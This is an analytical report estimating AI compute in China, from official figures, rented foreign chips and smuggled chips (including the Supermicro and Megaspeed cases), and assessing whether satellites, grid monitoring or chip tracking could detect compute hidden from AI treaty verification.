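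The official figures for both dates are 16-bit. The ministry's release, in China News Service's *工信部:一季度我国数字产业收入9.5万亿元 同比增长12.9%* (2026), labels the 1,882 exaflops "FP16" (16-bit). *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二* (高, 2026) gives the same label for the 2025 figure, which comes from the National Data Administration. The correct conversion for the end of 2025 is therefore about 1.6 million H100e. Comparing the chips at 8-bit speeds, as the H100e does, would give much the same result.

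That result fits the independent estimates well. It falls between the 1.36 million H100e of lawful chips and the roughly 2 million H100e total when Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips is added. The official figure doesn't distinguish between lawful and smuggled chips.

Confusion about precision has led to a false comparison. Global Times (2025), a Chinese state newspaper, reported that intelligent computing capacity grew from 90 exaflops at the end of 2024 to 788 in June 2025. The 90 was part of a national total of 280 exaflops, which the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025) gives at 32-bit precision. The 788 was almost certainly a 16-bit figure, because National Bureau of Statistics (2026) material reports 2,185 exaflops at 16-bit precision for June 2026, up 177% in a year, which implies about 788 a year earlier. Most of the apparent ninefold growth came from the change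 in precision. IDC and the server maker Inspur had estimated 725 exaflops for 2024, according to 谷 (2025). If that was also a 16-bit figure, capacity grew by only about 9% in those six months.

Even a genuine 32-bit total can't be reliably converted to H100e by dividing it by the H100's 67 trillion operations a second, because other chips lose less speed than the H100 in going from 8-bit to 32-bit arithmetic. An H20 is only 15% as fast as an H100 at 8-bit, but about two-thirds as fast in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. A million H20s would therefore supply 44 exaflops, nearly half of the official 90 for 2024, while adding only 150,000 H100e. CAICT's *先进计算暨算力发展指数蓝皮书（2024年）* put the world's AI capacity in 2023 at 875 exaflops, converted to 32-bit. Dividing that by 67 trillion would give 13 million H100s, but the AI chips sold in 2022 and 2023 came to only about 1.6 million H100e.

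Chinese agencies publish little about how they arrive at the total. They report it alongside the number of racks in data centres that are in use, so it probably leaves out chips still in warehouses. According to CGTN (2026), China's international state broadcaster, a national monitoring platform was connected to 1.37 million of the 1.88 million petaflops (1,880 exaflops) counted in March. The rest, more than a quarter of the total, must come from another source, such as estimates or reports by operators.

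Official bodies also disagree. For June 2026, Internet Info Agency (2026) quotes a figure of 2,400 exaflops from the head of a national data institute, 10% more than the 2,185 announced at a government press conference. Quarterly growth is uneven too. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026) reports 2,592 exaflops for the end of September, up 146% in a year, which implies about 1,050 in September 2025. To reach the 1,590 reported for December, China would have had to add the equivalent of 540,000 H100s in three months, about as much as Huawei made in the whole year. Wider coverage or a different method more likely explains much of that jump, especially since the September and December figures come from different agencies.

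### Chips rented abroad

Chinese companies can lawfully use many chips that they couldn't lawfully import. US export controls restrict shipments of advanced chips to China, but they do little to stop Chinese customers from renting the same chips over the internet from data centres in other countries. A chip that Oracle rents to ByteDance in Malaysia counts as Oracle's, and China's official total excludes it because that total covers data centres in China.

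ChinaTalk's median of 1.03 million H100e comes from a Monte Carlo simulation. ChinaTalk assigned ranges to known projects, including an Oracle site used by ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia, and others used by Tencent and Alibaba in Southeast Asia. It then applied a multiplier for undiscovered rentals. That multiplier is largely a guess, and ChinaTalk calls this part of its estimate "the mother of all uncertainties". None of the four large American cloud companies would tell ChinaTalk how much of their compute serves Chinese customers.

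*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a much wider range, from 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The upper figure is a ceiling based on the cloud capacity that American AI laboratories don't rent. If Chinese firms did rent 9 million H100e, they would be using more than half of the world's AI compute, because the 1.36 million H100e of lawful chips in China would bring their total to 10.4 million. But they would have to rent nearly all the capacity that American laboratories don't. A figure near 670,000 is more likely, according to the analysis, if press reports are accurate.

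An estimate based on demand could in principle include rented chips that no one has traced. Corvino's companion article, also called *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated how much compute Chinese developers would need to train their models and serve their users. This estimate was close to ChinaTalk's supply estimate, and the newsletter later summarised the two as 2.5 million to 2.8 million H100e. The authors worked separately, so the agreement is some evidence that the total is about right. The evidence is not strong, because the largest part of Corvino's estimate for running models assumes that Chinese businesses use AI at about 40% of the American level, and companies in both countries disclose little about their AI use.

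Counting rented chips may also understate their value to Chinese developers. The delay in sending data between China and foreign data centres probably doesn't prevent large-scale training on them, because the fast connections that training needs are between chips in the same data centre. A developer in Beijing can start a job in Johor and wait for the result. ChinaTalk argued that the delay probably would prevent such training, but Asia Society found in interviews in 2026 that Chinese companies still train their most advanced models largely on Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips, which they reach through partners abroad.

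## How many smuggled chips are in China?

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that China had 660,000 H100e of smuggled chips by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central figure is about 3% of the world total of 20 million H100e, and roughly a third of China's AI compute. At the top of the interval, smuggled chips would be 8% of the world total, and China would have more smuggled compute than lawful compute.

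Epoch AI reached the figure in two ways. It added up the chips that investigators and reporters believe smugglers diverted from lawful supply chains outside China, then scaled up the sum to allow for undiscovered cases. It also estimated how many sellers offer smuggled chips in China and how many chips each one handles. Nearly every smuggled chip has to be diverted abroad and then sold in China, so both methods should give about the same answer. The median estimates were 530,000 H100e for diversion and 700,000 for resale.

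### The known cases

Epoch AI's list of diversions in 2024 and 2025 has twelve entries, totaling about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. It leaves out attempts known to have failed. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the total.

| Case | Chips | H100e | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers | 80,000 | 141,000 | One guilty plea, one trial due in March 2027 |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | Criminal investigation, company denies wrongdoing |
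| Hao Global | 1,776 | 1,776 | Plea deal |
| Nine smaller cases | about 25,000 | about 28,000 | Mostly unproven allegations and press reports |

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to divert about $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. They were a co-founder, a sales manager in Taiwan and a contractor. Supermicro is not a defendant. Prosecutors allege that the servers went to a front company in Southeast Asia and that brokers sent them on to China.

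The contractor, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). The indictment alleges that Sun helped set up dummy servers for a US official's inspection in December 2025, after the real ones had gone to China. The co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty. The court moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026).

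Sun's plea to conspiracy is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China. Epoch AI's estimate of 141,000 H100e assumes that $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, which count as about 2.5 H100e each, and half of them Hoppers. The indictment gives a specific figure only for April and May 2025, when it alleges that $510 million worth of servers reached China. With the same mix of chips, that would be about 29,000 H100e. The indictment also alleges that most of the servers the front company ordered for the defendants went to China, so Epoch AI's model uses a range from half of the $2.5 billion to all of it.

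The evidence about Megaspeed is weaker. This Singapore cloud company imported Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 chips, according to a press investigation that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as possible diversions, and its model allows for anywhere from none to all of them reaching China. Some could have been in storage, in transit or at sites that Nvidia didn't inspect.

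The US government has since disclosed more about the case. According to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026), Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, and the Justice Department is now leading a criminal investigation. In November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed to the Entity List, a trade blacklist. The department cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

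Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026) reports that the company has hired an American law firm to count its chips. Singapore's police investigated suspected false declarations about server purchases and found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive, Alice Huang, had committed offences. They warned her for giving inaccurate information about her role and are still investigating the company.

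Two newer reports increase the suspicion. *Indonesian police find empty server racks during raid on Megaspeed subsidiary* (Soeriaatmadja, 2026) cites an anonymous senior Indonesian official, who said that police had found no AI chips at the subsidiary and that its racks seemed never to have been unpacked. The official alleged that most of Megaspeed's Nvidia hardware had probably gone to Indonesia, and that much of it had then gone to China. The claim that most of it went to Indonesia is hard to reconcile with the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found, if those were in Malaysia, as Epoch AI's account implies.

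The other report, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), describes Blackwell chips that two Chinese firms installed in a Shanghai data centre. A link between Huang and the building doesn't by itself show that the chips came from Megaspeed. Even if all 136,000 chips had gone to China, they would have amounted to about 300,000 H100e under Epoch AI's assumed mix of chips, instead of 111,000, a difference of about 1% of the world total.

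Very little of the 282,000 H100e is proven. A plea deal in the Hao Global case supports the belief that 1,776 chips reached China, less than 1% of the total. Two entries among the smaller cases, worth $250 million and $140 million, add up to the $390 million in a Singapore fraud case in which three people face charges.

### Scaling up for undiscovered cases

Epoch AI's diversion method amounts to this formula:

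smuggled compute = compute in known cases × fraction that reached China ÷ detection rate

The detection rate is the fraction of smuggling that investigators or journalists find. Dividing 282,000 by Epoch AI's median rate of about 25% would give 1.1 million H100e. The published median is half that because Epoch AI discounts the allegations before scaling them up. As a rough reconstruction of the discount, counting three-quarters of the Supermicro figure, half of the Megaspeed figure and all of the rest gives about 191,000 H100e. Multiplying by 80%, Epoch AI's median estimate of such reports' accuracy, leaves about 150,000.

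| Detection rate | Smuggled compute, from 150,000 H100e in known cases |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 600,000 H100e |
| 60% | 250,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

From the same evidence, a detection rate of 10% gives a total eight times as large as a rate of 80%, so the detection rate affects the estimate more than any detail of the cases. Doubts about the Megaspeed chips, for instance, change the known total by a much smaller factor.

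Epoch AI gives two versions of this range. The report's main text gives a 90% interval of 10% to 80% with a median of 25%, while a footnote gives 10% to 60% with a median of 24.5%. The footnote is probably closer to what the model used. In a log-normal distribution, the median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends, and √(0.10 × 0.60) is 24.5%, whereas √(0.10 × 0.80) is 28%. The discrepancy affects only the low end of the estimate, because the high end depends on the 10%, which is the same in both versions.

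Nobody has measured the detection rate for chip smuggling. Epoch AI's chosen rate draws on estimates that authorities detect about 25% of tax evasion and about 33% of corporate fraud. Epoch AI argues that detection should be more common than for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender can reveal years of earlier transactions. The argument is sensible, but investigators have no equivalent of the random audits that tax authorities can use to learn how much evasion they usually miss.

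Public records reveal very little about chip smuggling. The non-profit research group C4ADS (2026) searched trade data for 2023 to 2025 and found 50 diverted shipments of restricted Nvidia chips, worth about $13.4 million. It also searched Chinese government records for July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Together these are worth less than 1% of the value in the Supermicro case. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

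Nearly all the known volume therefore comes from a few large investigations, and the detection rate depends heavily on how many other schemes of that size exist. One undiscovered scheme as large as the alleged Supermicro one would add as many as 141,000 H100e, or 0.7% of the world total. But large schemes may be easier to find than small ones, since they need warehouses, front companies and many participants. If so, investigators could have found most of the smuggled compute even if most schemes remain undiscovered.

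Using a fixed detection rate can inflate the estimate when a new case comes to light. If investigators discovered another 100,000 H100e of alleged diversions, and 80% of the chips had reached China, dividing by a 25% detection rate would add 320,000 H100e to the estimate. But if the new case was part of the hidden smuggling that the model had already allowed for, the detection rate should go up and the total should stay the same. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro news, although the smuggling was already over.

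In principle, reporters could roughly estimate the detection rate by tracing the smuggled chips on sale in China and finding what fraction came from schemes already known to investigators. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that over $1 billion worth of smuggled chips had been sold there in about three months, or 44,000 H100e by Epoch AI's conversion. If half of these came from known schemes, the 150,000 H100e in known cases would imply a total of about 300,000, and if only a tenth did, the total would be about 1.5 million. The newspaper found that Supermicro servers were popular with the sellers, but Epoch AI couldn't tell how many had come through the people now charged.

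### Counting the sellers

Selling export-controlled chips is not illegal within China, so many sellers advertise openly and talk to reporters. In the summer of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 stores that claimed to have the chips. Epoch AI turns such reports into a total as follows:

smuggled chips = number of sellers × chips per seller per year ÷ fraction of smuggled chips that go through sellers

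Epoch AI's 90% interval for the number of sellers in 2024 is 38 to 150, which implies a median of about 75. If 75 sellers sold an average of 2,000 chips each that year, they would have sold 150,000 in total. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips go through such sellers and buyers arrange the rest themselves. Dividing 150,000 by 0.82 gives about 183,000 smuggled chips. Epoch AI's actual estimate for 2024, which uses both methods, is 169,000.

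The number of chips per seller is much less certain than the number of sellers. Epoch AI's range is 204 to 12,000 a year, a nearly 60-fold difference, and the evidence is mostly what sellers have told reporters. Many said they sold dozens of chips a month. One told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and another described an order for 2,000.

With a range this wide, a few large sellers can account for much of the market. One, Gate of the Era, reportedly sold almost $400 million of chips in the months after the United States restricted the H20 in April 2025. To allow for sellers of this size, Epoch AI raised its upper limit for those months to 40,000 chips a year. In the example above, one extra seller at that rate would increase the market by more than a quarter. The *New York Times* spoke to only 11 of the stores it found, so it could easily have missed the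 largest.

Counting advertisements can also lead to an overestimate, because a broker may offer chips that it doesn't yet have, and several brokers may offer the same shipment. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the US think tank Center for a New American Security, found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. It calculated that the listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024, but called the data patchy and likely unreliable.

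Fewer articles reported the number of sellers in 2025. Epoch AI couldn't tell whether the market had grown or shrunk, so it widened its range for that year to between 20 and 200.

### Combining the two methods

Epoch AI used a simulation to combine its diversion and resale results. Each round draws one random value from each and takes a weighted average that favours diversion. For example, draws of 300,000 and 1.5 million, weighted 60% and 40%, would average 780,000. A high draw from one method often coincides with a lower draw from the other, so the averages are less spread out than the draws.

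Averaging draws from the two methods narrows the interval. Its lower end is 290,000 H100e, compared with 180,000 and 230,000 for the separate methods. Averaging also raises the median, because both sets of results include a few very high values that pull the mean above the median, and averages of draws tend to move towards the mean. Epoch AI acknowledges both effects.

We can check roughly how much they matter by treating both sets of results as independent and log-normal. Under these assumptions, weights of 60% and 40% reproduce Epoch AI's published figures almost exactly. The table compares Epoch AI's approach with two alternatives.

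| Method | Median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion only | 530,000 | 180,000–1.6 million |
| Resale only | 700,000 | 230,000–2.3 million |
| Average of random draws (Epoch AI) | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Pooling as two independent measurements | about 600,000 | about 270,000–1.3 million |
| Mixture, 60% diversion and 40% resale | about 600,000 | about 190,000–1.9 million |

Pooling is the usual way to combine two measurements of the same thing, and it gives more weight to the more precise one. It makes sense if both methods are sound and their errors are unrelated. If one method may be wrong, it makes sense to use a mixture instead. In each round, the computer picks one method, with a 60% chance that it is the diversion method, and keeps that method's draw unchanged. Because it doesn't average the draws, a mixture keeps the extreme values from both methods.

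The mixture seems the better choice. One method depends on the detection rate and the other on the number of chips per seller, and either input could be badly wrong. Their errors may also be related, because five of the cases appear in both sets of evidence, and some of the chips that the *Financial Times* found on sale may have come from the Supermicro scheme.

Changing the method lowers the median by only about a tenth, but it affects the low end more. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the true total is above 300,000 H100e, whereas under the mixture there is about a one in six chance that it is lower. At the high end, 1.9 million H100e would be just over 9% of the world total, compared with 8% in Epoch AI's version.

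### Why the other estimates are weak confirmation

CNAS and ChinaTalk have published lower figures. CNAS gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024, with a plausible range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. ChinaTalk estimated that smugglers had brought in 452,000 H100e in all by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 194,000 to 1.3 million.

| Median estimate | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
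|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | about 140,000 | same as CNAS | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | no estimate | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| H100e, 2024 | about 103,000 | about 140,000 | 159,000 |
| H100e, 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 | 480,000 |
| H100e, total | no estimate | 452,000 | 663,000 |

Part of the difference comes from the mix of chips. ChinaTalk counts every chip smuggled in 2024 as one H100e. In the CNAS estimate, about a third were older and slower A100s, and Epoch AI converts the CNAS figure to only 103,000 H100e. For 2025, Epoch AI assumes a higher proportion of Blackwells than ChinaTalk does. With Epoch AI's mix, ChinaTalk's 216,000 chips for that year would come to about 370,000 H100e, which would close a third of the gap between the ChinaTalk and Epoch AI estimates, and the rest of the gap comes from the number of chips.

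The intervals overlap a good deal, but this is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because they share methods and assumptions. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS and used a similar simulation for 2025. Epoch AI based its resale method on the CNAS model and borrowed the CNAS ranges for the number of sellers in 2024 and the number of chips each one handles. All three rely on many of the same newspaper investigations. If sellers exaggerated their business to reporters, all three estimates could be too high, and comparing them wouldn't reveal the error.

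CNAS modelled two ways of smuggling chips into China. Smugglers can set up shell companies to buy fairly small numbers from resellers in other countries, or run real cloud companies that order large numbers directly and send some of them to China. The allegations against Megaspeed resemble the second method. CNAS describes its result as an extrapolation from known cases, so it is not a count of confirmed smuggling.

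In 2024 a Chinese start-up founder told the *Financial Times* that China had more than 100,000 H100s, a chip that Nvidia couldn't lawfully sell there. That figure loosely fits these models, but it was one person's guess.

China's official figure, equal to about 1.6 million H100e, provides another rough check. Subtracting ChinaTalk's 1.36 million for the lawful stock leaves only 240,000 H100e for smuggled chips, less than the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. But a 20% error in the lawful stock would either more than double this remainder or reduce it to zero. Data centre operators may also leave smuggled chips out of their reports.

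### Chips that the world total already includes

Most smuggled chips start out as ordinary sales, so they are already in Epoch AI's world total, probably under "Other" in the ownership figures.

For example, a server containing 72 Blackwell chips, or about 180 H100e, was found in Shanghai. Its Taiwanese manufacturer, Gigabyte, says it shipped the server to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai* (2026). Radar Digital's *Gigabyte traces Blackwell chips from China to Malaysia* (2026) reports that Chinese documents list the server as collateral for a loan of about $14 million. Nvidia's revenue would include the chips wherever the server ended up.

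Adding 660,000 H100e to the world total would therefore count the same chips twice. The total should stay at 20 million, with the chips moved from "Other" to China. This raises China's share from just under 7%, for the lawful stock alone, to about 10%, or to about 15% at the top of Epoch AI's interval. Chips stolen before Nvidia sold them would need to be added to the total, but none of the large known cases involved such thefts.

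Smuggled chips may also be less useful than their rated speed suggests. ChinaTalk notes that Nvidia wouldn't service large groups of them, and that it's unclear how well other engineers could repair them. Chips bought in small lots from many sellers are harder to assemble into one large cluster.

### What may have changed in 2026

Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025 and includes no numerical forecast for 2026. Demand for smuggled chips should fall if Chinese companies can buy good ones lawfully, and President Trump decided in December 2025 to allow sales of the H200 to China. But a US official told Congress on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had not yet sold any (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). On the supply side, the Supermicro charges and the action against Megaspeed have probably made large diversions riskier.

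New cases are still appearing. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 servers. If each server held eight chips, a common design, the case would involve about 7,300 chips, or 18,500 H100e if all were Blackwells. That would make it one of the largest cases so far, but only about a seventh the size of the alleged Supermicro diversion.

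Two simple scenarios suggest how much smuggled compute China could have by the end of 2026. If smugglers moved 280,000 chips that year, as Epoch AI estimates they did in 2025, and all were Blackwells, they would add about 700,000 H100e and bring the total to nearly 1.4 million. If smuggled compute instead grew 2.5-fold, in line with chip sales, it would add 1.2 million H100e and bring the total to about 1.9 million. Smuggled chips would make up just under 3% of a world total of roughly 50 million H100e in the first scenario and just under 4% in the second.

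## How much compute could a government hold in secret?

A government can build up AI compute secretly and without smuggling if it buys chips lawfully, or takes them from a domestic factory, and doesn't disclose them. Analysts may still have counted these chips. Nvidia's revenue includes every sale, so chips bought secretly from Nvidia are part of the world total, but they aren't attributed to an owner.

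### Public evidence of government compute

The US government openly owns some large machines. The El Capitan supercomputer, which runs classified simulations of nuclear weapons, has AMD chips equal to about 44,000 H100e, or 0.2% of the world total at the end of 2025. In October 2025 the Energy Department announced Solstice, a planned machine with 100,000 Nvidia Blackwells, or about 250,000 H100e. Some military machines are much smaller. *NPS Unveils NVIDIA-Built AI Supercomputer* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Naval Postgraduate School has launched an Nvidia DGX GB300. The standard version has 72 chips, or about 180 H100e.

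Much of the government's classified AI work depends on private companies. In September 2026 the Pentagon was preparing to move all of its classified AI work from Anthropic to other suppliers within weeks, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). CoreWeave and the defence contractor Leidos plan to run CoreWeave's cloud in data centres accredited for the most sensitive intelligence (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

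Amazon has offered US intelligence agencies up to $1 billion in cloud credits (Konkel, 2026, *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*). If the agencies spent all of it in one year on Blackwells at $3 an hour, they could rent about 38,000 chips, or 95,000 H100e. Amazon also said in November 2025 that it would build nearly 1.3 GW of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, with construction starting in 2026. At 864 H100e per MW, that would be about 1.1 million H100e.

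A table of owners would list most of these chips under Amazon or CoreWeave. The chips aren't secret, but outsiders can only infer how many of them do government work. The boundary between private and government compute is also unclear. *The unlikely role of Operation Epic Fury* (Terrill, 2026) reports that in a lawsuit over pollution from AI data centres in Mississippi, the Justice Department argued that national security requires the sites. That is evidence of the government's interest in the sites, but not of how much of their computing it uses.

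China's government publishes much less. Its official total for AI capacity has no separate figure for the armed forces. Epoch AI has a category for chips sold to Chinese buyers, but warns that the government doesn't necessarily own them. China kept its Sunway OceanLight supercomputer only partly secret. It never entered the machine in the Top500 ranking, but scientists published work they had done on it, and one team won a major computing prize in 2021. The team reported 4.4 exaflops in low-precision arithmetic, about as much as 4,400 H100s at their peak 16-bit speed. There is no similar evidence of a secret Chinese stock of hundreds of thousands of H100e, but one could still exist.

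### Few factories, few places to buy

Any government that wants the best chips has to get them from a few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten's *How to Catch a GPU* (July 2026), a paper on enforcing AI treaties, describes the bottlenecks. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for leading AI chips today, because it would have to be so large and complex.

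A secret programme would therefore get most of its chips from a supply that analysts already count. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) likewise expect that even classified programmes bought their chips through channels that investigators could trace at some point. If so, the number of chips without a known owner gives a rough upper limit on secret holdings.

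Koopmanschap and Barten took their figures for the end of 2025 from Epoch AI's ownership data.

| Group | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to a named company | 15.7 million | 78% |
| Chinese buyers | 1.12 million | 6% |
| Other owners | 3.36 million | 17% |
| Total | 20.2 million | |

They call the units "chips", but the figures are clearly in H100 equivalents (H100e). The total matches Epoch AI's estimate of the world's AI compute, and Epoch's H100e estimates for the five hyperscalers, xAI and CoreWeave add up to 15.7 million. The difference matters because a million H100e could be as few as 400,000 Blackwell chips.

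Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving "on the order of a million chips unaccounted for". They don't show a calculation, but a rough one gives a similar result. If smaller cloud companies own half of the 3.36 million H100e in the "other" group, which is a guess, they have about 1.7 million. Smuggled chips probably account for another 660,000, Tesla for 120,000 and El Capitan for 44,000. That leaves about 860,000 H100e.

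The million is also a loose limit on the largest hidden cluster, and Koopmanschap and Barten use it that way. Nobody knows who ended up with most of the smuggled chips, and if the Chinese government has them, its secret stock could exceed a million H100e. No one has inspected the 15.7 million H100e in the traced group either. Epoch AI assigned most of them using estimates of each company's share of chip sales. If Microsoft accounted for 18% of Nvidia's data centre revenue instead of 21%, about 200,000 H100e from the first three quarters of 2025 would belong to someone else.

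These errors are still small compared with a majority. If one government had secretly held the entire 4.5 million, it would have had 22% of the world's AI compute, less than Google had.

### Chips made inside China

The limit works best when the seller publishes its revenue. Huawei doesn't publish its AI chip output, and China's government could take some of the chips straight from the factory in a transfer that might not appear in any public account. Epoch AI assigns all of Huawei's chips to Chinese customers, so an error in the estimated output affects the estimates of both China's holding and the world total. No independent list of buyers would reveal the error.

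SMIC's factories are not secret, but outside estimates of Huawei's output in 2025 differ by about half a million H100e. The memory shortage probably keeps the possible error well below what the factories alone would allow. If Huawei secretly made twice as many chips in 2025 as Epoch AI estimates, China would have about 530,000 more H100e, or 2.6% of the world total. Reaching 10 million H100e would take about 13 million of Huawei's 910C chips, more than 20 times its estimated output of that model in 2025. Such an expansion would also need a lot of chipmaking equipment, and the foreign companies that still supply much of China's advanced equipment know how much they have delivered.

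### Can satellites find the buildings?

A secret stock of chips has to run somewhere to be useful. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Such a site needs cooling towers or large chillers that are unusual on a building of its size. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket.

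Only one small study supports "reliably". In it, Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample but missed all four smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis, and add that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Searching a whole country for a data centre is also harder than recognising one in a picture. The United States has about 5.9 million commercial buildings. If a program wrongly flagged 1% of them, investigators would have 59,000 false alarms to check. Public researchers miss sites much larger than 10 MW. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are too obscure for it to find, and that many sites under 100 MW could together hold a significant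 amount of compute. At 864 H100e per MW, twelve sites of 100 MW would hold about a million H100e.

A limit set in megawatts also allows more compute as chips improve. Google's Omaha site now has about 840 H100e per megawatt of IT power. Epoch AI projects that the site will have 904,000 H100e on 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028, or nearly 2,300 per MW. A 10 MW site with that efficiency could hold about 23,000 H100e.

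All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think hiding a site with 100,000 H100e would be difficult, but they can't rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000.

### What the electricity grid can reveal

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites than satellites can, at least when investigators have access to the records. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), published in November, calculates what investigators could detect this way in the United States. Parshall based the calculations on national building surveys, electricity meter recordings and measurements from a university campus, and didn't search for real hidden data centres.

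The smallest site in the study has 16 H100s. Owners could keep a cluster of that size without registering it under a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligent AI. With their servers, 16 H100s draw about 16 kW, and cooling brings the total to about 26 kW. That is about as much as 20 American households use, so the site would be conspicuous on a home's electricity meter.

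Among businesses, the pattern of use is more revealing than the amount. Parshall measures it with the load factor:

load factor = average load ÷ peak load

Most businesses use far more electricity by day than by night, so a typical load factor (average power divided by peak power) is about 0.5. Chips that train a model around the clock have a load factor close to 1. About 943,000 US commercial buildings use more than 25 kW on average, but very few have such a steady load. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kW, only six had a median monthly load factor above 0.9. In a model of the whole country's buildings, only about eight out of 492,000 did. If the sample's rate applied to all 492,000, investigators would have about 3,700 buildings to visit. The true number is uncertain because the sample wasn't random and the model may make buildings' electricity use look more regular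 than it is.

Electricity companies have found loads of this size before. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. Parshall estimates that about 4,000 sites were operating at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kW. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and used the differences to locate thefts. It reduced annual losses by more than 80%.

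Meter data alone won't expose a site that someone has deliberately concealed. For these cases, Parshall calculates how many places inspectors would have to visit at random. If inspectors visit a fraction f of all candidate places, and k of those places hold hidden chips, then:

chance of finding at least one site = 1 − (1 − f)^k

Suppose a developer secretly trains a model with 10^26 operations over two years, using groups of 16 chips. This would take about 130 sites, and Parshall estimates that there are 235,000 candidate places. Inspecting about 2.3% of them would give a 95% chance of finding at least one of the developer's sites. That is roughly 2,650 inspections a year for two years, compared with about 30,000 a year by the US workplace safety agency.

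A smaller run is harder to catch because it needs fewer sites. A run of 10^25 operations needs only 13, and inspectors would have to make about 24,000 visits a year. Under assumptions less favourable to the inspectors, they would have to make 40,000 visits. All of these figures assume that an inspector who visits the right place always finds the chips.

Parshall leaves out sites that generate their own power off the grid, and assumes that investigators can trust the electricity data. That assumption is reasonable for a government looking for illegal private sites at home, but not for one investigating another country, because the country under suspicion would control the records. The study is therefore good evidence that private groups would struggle to hide many small sites from their own government, but it provides little evidence about whether a government could hide chips from other countries.

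### The case for tracking chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart of MIRI (2024), argues that investigators should track chips instead of trying to find secret data centres, because the sites that matter may be too small to find reliably. Developers can increasingly train one model across several locations, so a treaty might have to cover groups of 5,000 chips. A group of 5,000 H100s draws about 6 MW, which is below the limit for satellite detection. The number of operations chips perform per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year, so the same amount of compute needs less power over time.

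A search for data centres would also find many that aren't used for AI. In 2024, ordinary computing used more than 80% of data centres' electricity. Some data centres house governments' classified networks, and officials would be reluctant to let foreign inspectors in. AI chips are closer to what a treaty would regulate, and fewer than 20 factories can make them. Scher and Thiergart would still monitor large data centres, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable.

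Koopmanschap and Barten's argument is strong for new chips from TSMC. It is weaker for the millions of chips that companies have already sold, because a register that starts today can't show where those chips are now. They answer that investigators would need to search for existing chips only once, when a treaty began, if they tracked every new chip after that. But tracking also depends on the cooperation of the country where the chips are made. If China refused to let inspectors into SMIC's factories, chip tracking would leave the same gap as the sales figures do now.

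### One forbidden training run or half the world's compute

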